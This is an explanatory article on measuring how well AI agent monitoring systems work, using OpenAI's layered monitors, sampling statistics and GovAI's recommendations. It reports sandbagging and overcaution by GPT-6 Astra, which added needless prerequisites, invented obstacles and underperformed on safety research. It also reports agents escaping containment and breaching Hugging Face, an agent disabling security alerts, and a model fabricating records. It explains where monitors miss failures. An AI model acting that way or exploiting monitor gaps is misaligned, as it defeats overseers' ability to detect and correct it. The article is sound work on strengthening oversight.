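Layer 3 reviews sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's own record with evidence from outside the conversation, much as the refund check does. For work that skips layer 3, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly. When OpenAI has paging on, high-priority security alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically.

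OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. It describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside measures such as isolated training environments. These protections can make up for one another's failures, but within the monitoring system, a case that the layer 1 reviewer wrongly dismisses does not reach the layer 2 investigators.

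### What alert counts leave open

In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. At that rate of fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, the imagined service would produce fewer than ten a day.

Since the number of false alarms can't exceed the number of alerts, the false alarm rate at this severity must also have been very low. It may have been close to the 0.009% that the imagined service needs for a precision of one half. But precision also depends on how many alerts were real, which can't be determined from the total.

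Deliberate tests make precision harder to interpret. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests, 100 from genuine problems in ordinary work and 400 from harmless runs. Precision is 60% if the tests count as real failures, but 20% among the alerts from ordinary work. The published total would be the same whether ordinary work produced 500 alerts for genuine problems or none.

The count also leaves out the work that earlier layers did. A system could produce 1,000 final alerts after an automatic reviewer had dismissed 2,000 runs or a million. With a million, computing would cost far more, and far more failures would be at risk of wrongful dismissal.

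Changes in the alert count over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that changing users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. If alerts fall from 1,000 to 500, the new model may behave better, employees may have run fewer tests, or the monitors may be missing more failures.

### Layers behind an unsupervised detector

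OpenAI's probes are classifiers, and its reviewer and investigators are language models with instructions about what to look for. Most of the system therefore relies on known kinds of misbehaviour. An unsupervised detector could replace the probes, since the later layers can review a run regardless of how it was flagged. The arithmetic of layers and the cost rule would still apply, but the detector wouldn't necessarily have the low alert rate that OpenAI reports.

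Because an anomaly score doesn't show what might be wrong, its alarms can take longer to review. The operator can speed up reviews by attaching to each alarm the features that raised its score, such as "40 date changes, usual number 1". If this cut the average review from ten minutes to two, the 1,009 daily alarms would take 34 hours to review, a day's work for about four reviewers.

A larger problem is that an instructed checker may discard new kinds of failure, which are the main reason to use an unsupervised detector. Suppose six of the imagined service's ten daily failures are of known kinds and four are new. The detector catches 90% of both. The checker recognises 90% of the known failures it receives, but only 25% of the new ones, because its instructions don't describe them. Reviewers then see about five of the six known failures and only about one of the four new ones.

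The LLM judge that accepted the version-history exploit made this kind of mistake. A more capable checker would help. Instructing the checker to escalate anything it can't explain would also help, but it would let through more false alarms.

An operator can also send some anomalies straight to human reviewers, bypassing the checker. Reviewing the 20 highest-scoring runs each day takes three hours and 20 minutes. If those runs often contain harmless rarities such as school parties, reviewers can choose runs that differ from one another, as Hodoscope does. When they find a new kind of failure, they can add it to the checker's instructions and test the checker again.

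### From alarm to response

Even a correct alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. An alert on 27 June 2026 came two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not prevent the break-in. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not turned on the monitors for misaligned behaviour during the evaluations in which the incident began, so they could not have given a further warning at the start.

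The response was much faster in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened its containment.

Many teams take far longer. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, about 40% of participants said they took three days or more to detect and fix a problem. An airline can still issue a missing refund after three days, but a passenger whose agent booked the wrong date may already have missed the flight.

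The robot experiments show how early the chance to recover can disappear. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed attempts from many saved points to see whether they could still succeed. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had a point from which continuing gave at least a 50% chance of success. In those 14, the last such point came at a median of step 44, long before the monitor's average alarm at step 133. When the scripted recovery was also an option, 34 of the 66 failures had such a point. Some alarms that came too late for continuing to work were therefore still early enough for the scripted recovery.

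Someone also has to be responsible for receiving alarms. OpenAI doesn't routinely send cases flagged by its monitoring of outside customers to its own human reviewers. According to its developer documentation, the system can block further steps in some conversations, depending on how the customer's software connects to the model. In others, it can send an alert to an address the customer has set up, but the conversation continues. If the customer's security team doesn't read those alerts, the monitor doesn't affect the outcome.

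Agents can also interfere with alarms by accident. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An operator who counts only the alerts that arrive could mistake the missing alerts for an absence of problems. Operators could catch this by sending a test alert through the same channel every hour and checking that it arrives.

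## Estimating how many failures a monitor misses

Reviewers count false alarms as they read flagged runs, but missed failures are among the unflagged runs, which nobody reads. If the imagined service's monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, reviewers can find nine of the day's ten failures, and the tenth is somewhere in the 98,991 unflagged runs.

An operator who calculates sensitivity from the reviewed runs alone will get nine out of nine, or 100%. A monitor that caught only two of the ten failures would also score 100%, because reviewers see only the failures it flags. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

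Finding some failures without the monitor reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the monitor catches five of ten failures and a customer complains about one of the other five. The operator then knows of six failures, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 83% (five of six) when it is really 50%.

The operator could instead look only at failures that customers complained about and count how many the monitor had flagged. That works if customers are equally likely to complain about caught and missed failures, but obvious failures tend to attract both complaints and alarms. Suppose six of the ten failures are obvious, and the monitor catches all six and one of the other four. If customers complain only about obvious failures, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 70%.

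OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study from the AI governance research institute GovAI. The study points out that this result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Employees sometimes notice failures that monitors miss. OpenAI's researchers saw the company's GPT-6 Astra model add unnecessary prerequisites to safety research tasks, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

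### What a few known failures can show

A small set of known failures gives only an imprecise estimate of a monitor's sensitivity, even if the set is unbiased. If the monitor has sensitivity s and the failures are independent, it catches all n of them with probability sⁿ. A monitor with a sensitivity of about 74% would catch ten out of ten failures 5% of the time, so a perfect result on ten failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that sensitivity is above about 74%.

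| Known failures | Caught | Lower limit on sensitivity (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 30 | 30 | 90% |
| 30 | 27 | 76% |
| 300 | 300 | 99% |

When a monitor misses none of n failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The same approximation applies to the false alarm rate when a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless runs, but failures are much rarer than harmless runs. The imagined service takes a month to produce 300 failures, and the operator would have to find all of them without the monitor's help.

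These limits also assume that the failures are independent. If one software fault caused all ten known failures, the monitor may have caught them all for the same reason. The result is then almost no evidence of how well the monitor catches other kinds of failure.

### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs

The most direct way to find missed failures is to review a random sample of unflagged runs, such as the 5% that OpenAI sends on from its probes. In the imagined service, a 5% sample contains about 4,950 runs a day. If the monitor misses one failure a day, the sample will include one every 20 days on average, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. At ten minutes per run, people would need 825 hours to read each day's sample, so an automatic checker has to read it first. If the checker has a 1% false alarm rate, it will flag nearly 1,000 harmless runs over the 20 days, and people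 will need about 165 hours to read them for each missed failure in the sample.

Suppose the sample contains three missed failures from a 60-day period. Each represents 20, so the operator estimates that the monitor missed 60 failures in that time. The monitor caught 540, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 540 / 600, or 90%. Because this estimate is based on only three missed failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 75% to 98%.

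Finding no missed failures in the sample is also weak evidence at first. After 20 days without one, the monitor could still be missing three a day, which would put its sensitivity at 75%. A poor monitor is easier to detect, because if it missed five failures a day, the sample would contain one every four days on average.

These estimates depend on the checker recognising the failures it reads. If it recognises only half of them, the operator will underestimate the number of missed failures by half. Some failures may also be impossible to recognise from a single run. In OpenAI's tests on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of hidden scoring items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Someone reading one of the safety research runs would probably see only a model doing badly on a hard task.

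OpenAI's 5% sample can reveal failures that the probes miss, but not those that the model-based reviewer misses, because that same reviewer reads the sample. The sample also excludes the internal Codex traffic and frontier training runs that skip the probes. OpenAI says its other ways of evaluating the system include audits of current internal traffic.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

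If missed failures tend to score just below the threshold, the operator can find more of them by sampling runs in that range more heavily. For example, an operator who reviews half of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and one in 40 of the remaining 93,991 would review about 4,850 runs a day, slightly fewer than with the 5% sample.

To estimate the total number of missed failures, the operator weights each one found by the inverse of its chance of selection:

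estimated missed failures = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the probability that the operator selected run i for review, and the sum covers the missed failures that reviewers found. A failure from the high-scoring group counts as two, and one from the rest counts as 40.

Suppose the monitor misses 60 failures in 60 days, 48 of them in the high-scoring group. On average, reviewers will find 24 of those 48 and 0.3 of the other 12. The weighted estimate therefore averages 24 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 60, the correct total. An operator who forgot the weights and divided the 24.3 failures by the overall sampling rate of 4.9% would estimate nearly 500.

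This sample contains eight times as many missed failures as the uniform one, which gives engineers more examples to learn from. The estimate of the total improves less, and its standard error falls from about 34 failures to 23. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring runs, where each failure found adds 40 to the estimate. If all 60 missed failures had low scores, the standard error would be about 48, higher than with uniform sampling.

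Low-scoring failures are a particular concern with anomaly detectors, because a failure that looks normal can score far below the threshold. The operator therefore has to keep sampling low-scoring runs, since no weighting can account for failures among runs that have no chance of being selected.

OpenAI describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most valuable data for evaluating a model's safety. Choosing runs this way may find more failures per hour of review, but to estimate how many failures exist, reviewers need to know each run's chance of being selected.

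### Inserting simulated failures

An operator can also insert simulated failures into the monitor's input and count how many the monitor flags. The operator knows the correct answers in advance and can create hundreds of cases instead of waiting for failures to occur.

Suppose the airline's operator inserts 100 runs in which the agent promises a refund and never issues it, and the monitor flags 95. Its sensitivity to these simulated failures is 95%, with a lower confidence limit of about 90%. Suppose also that only three of the ten real failures each day are missing refunds, and the monitor catches half of the other seven. If it catches 95% of the real missing refunds, its overall sensitivity is about 64%, far below the 90% limit. The confidence limit accounts for chance in a sample of 100 but not for how well the simulated failures represent the real ones.

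Simulated failures are more reliable for comparing monitors on the same cases, but the comparison can still favour one monitor unfairly. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

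Simulated failures can also test the steps after the monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of simulated failures, an automatic checker passes on 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they receive. Then only about 50% of the simulated failures lead to a response. Inserting simulated failures into the random sample of unflagged runs would similarly show what share of missed failures its reviewers recognise.

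OpenAI also provokes misbehaviour in test environments and checks whether its safeguards would detect it. In one case, a model fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such failures come from a real model, but the model may behave differently outside a test. OpenAI reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

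### Replaying recorded incidents

Replaying an incident means running a monitor on the records of a past failure. OpenAI did this with the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. It says that in the replay, its revised system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying that responders could have interrupted the activity "well before our models were able to access external services".

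The replay used a real failure, so it doesn't depend on a simulation being realistic. However, OpenAI had revised the system after the incident, which creates a problem similar to the one there would be if the airline's engineer tested the refund rule only on the runs used to write it. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

Even if the incident had been new to the system, catching one failure out of one would show only that sensitivity is above 5%, at 95% confidence. The agents' many actions during the incident don't count as separate failures for this purpose, because they were all part of the same attack.

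The replay also doesn't measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. A monitor that flagged every run would have raised the alarm even sooner. To learn how many false alarms come with the early warning, the operator would have to apply the same version of the monitor, with the same thresholds, to ordinary runs and count its alarms.

False alarms can also delay the response to a correct alert. According to Diario TI, they prevent OpenAI from running its paging system around the clock for all work. Only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Paging for other traffic is limited to working hours, and it is off for internal Codex traffic. The July incident began in an evaluation, so under these rules a similar alert on a Friday night might wait until Monday, and a 30-hour lead would not be enough. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody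 dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

Replays are most useful for checking that later versions of a monitor still catch a known failure. If an update causes the monitor to miss the July incident, OpenAI will know something has gone wrong. Catching the incident again adds little to the estimate of sensitivity, because it is still only one incident.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

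The GovAI study examined offline monitoring, in which monitors and human reviewers check the actions of a company's internal AI agents afterwards. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such monitoring. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not tell how effective either company's system was overall.

Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached human reviewers. Later filters can discard cases that a monitor correctly flagged, so the published rate may be much higher than the share of attacks that the whole system catches. OpenAI compared its monitor with employee reports, but outsiders cannot use that comparison to estimate how many less obvious failures the monitor missed.

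GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making simulated attacks resemble real ones, since the two shares based on them would otherwise mean little.

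None of these recommendations covers false alarms. A company could do well on all of them with a system that sends huge numbers of harmless runs to reviewers. The number of alarms and the share that are real would show whether reviewers could keep up.

In October 2026, after the GovAI study, OpenAI gave more information about its monitoring system's coverage and delay. It said it monitors all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Diario TI found no numerical detection rates in OpenAI's description.

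Coverage matters because a monitor can't catch failures in runs it never reads. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the version of OpenAI's monitoring system in use until 21 July 2026. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system had not been checking agents when they summarised their earlier work. If the full 10% went unreviewed and failures were as common there as in the rest of the traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of the failures in the traffic it read would have caught only 81% of all failures. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the two organisations found.

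### Figures a monitoring report should state

An operator can describe a monitor's performance with seven figures. The table gives example entries for the imagined service after 60 days.

| Figure | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One complete run |
| Base rate estimate | 0.01% of runs: 540 failures caught and an estimated 60 missed, out of 6 million runs |
| Coverage | 100% of runs, including tool records |
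| Alarms per day | 1,009, excluding deliberate tests |
| Precision after review | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity, with interval and source | 90% (95% interval 75% to 98%), from a random 5% sample of unflagged runs |
| Delay | Median of 20 minutes from failure to alarm and three hours from alarm to review |

The source of the sensitivity figure matters as much as its interval. The report should give results from simulated failures and replays separately from those of the random sample, with the number of cases and the kinds of failure they cover. Averaging them together would give a figure that doesn't describe any real set of runs. If the random sample contains no missed failures, the report should give the lower limit on sensitivity instead of claiming 100%.

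The median delay covers only failures the monitor caught. A monitor that misses every slow, hard-to-detect failure can therefore have a shorter median delay than one that eventually catches them.
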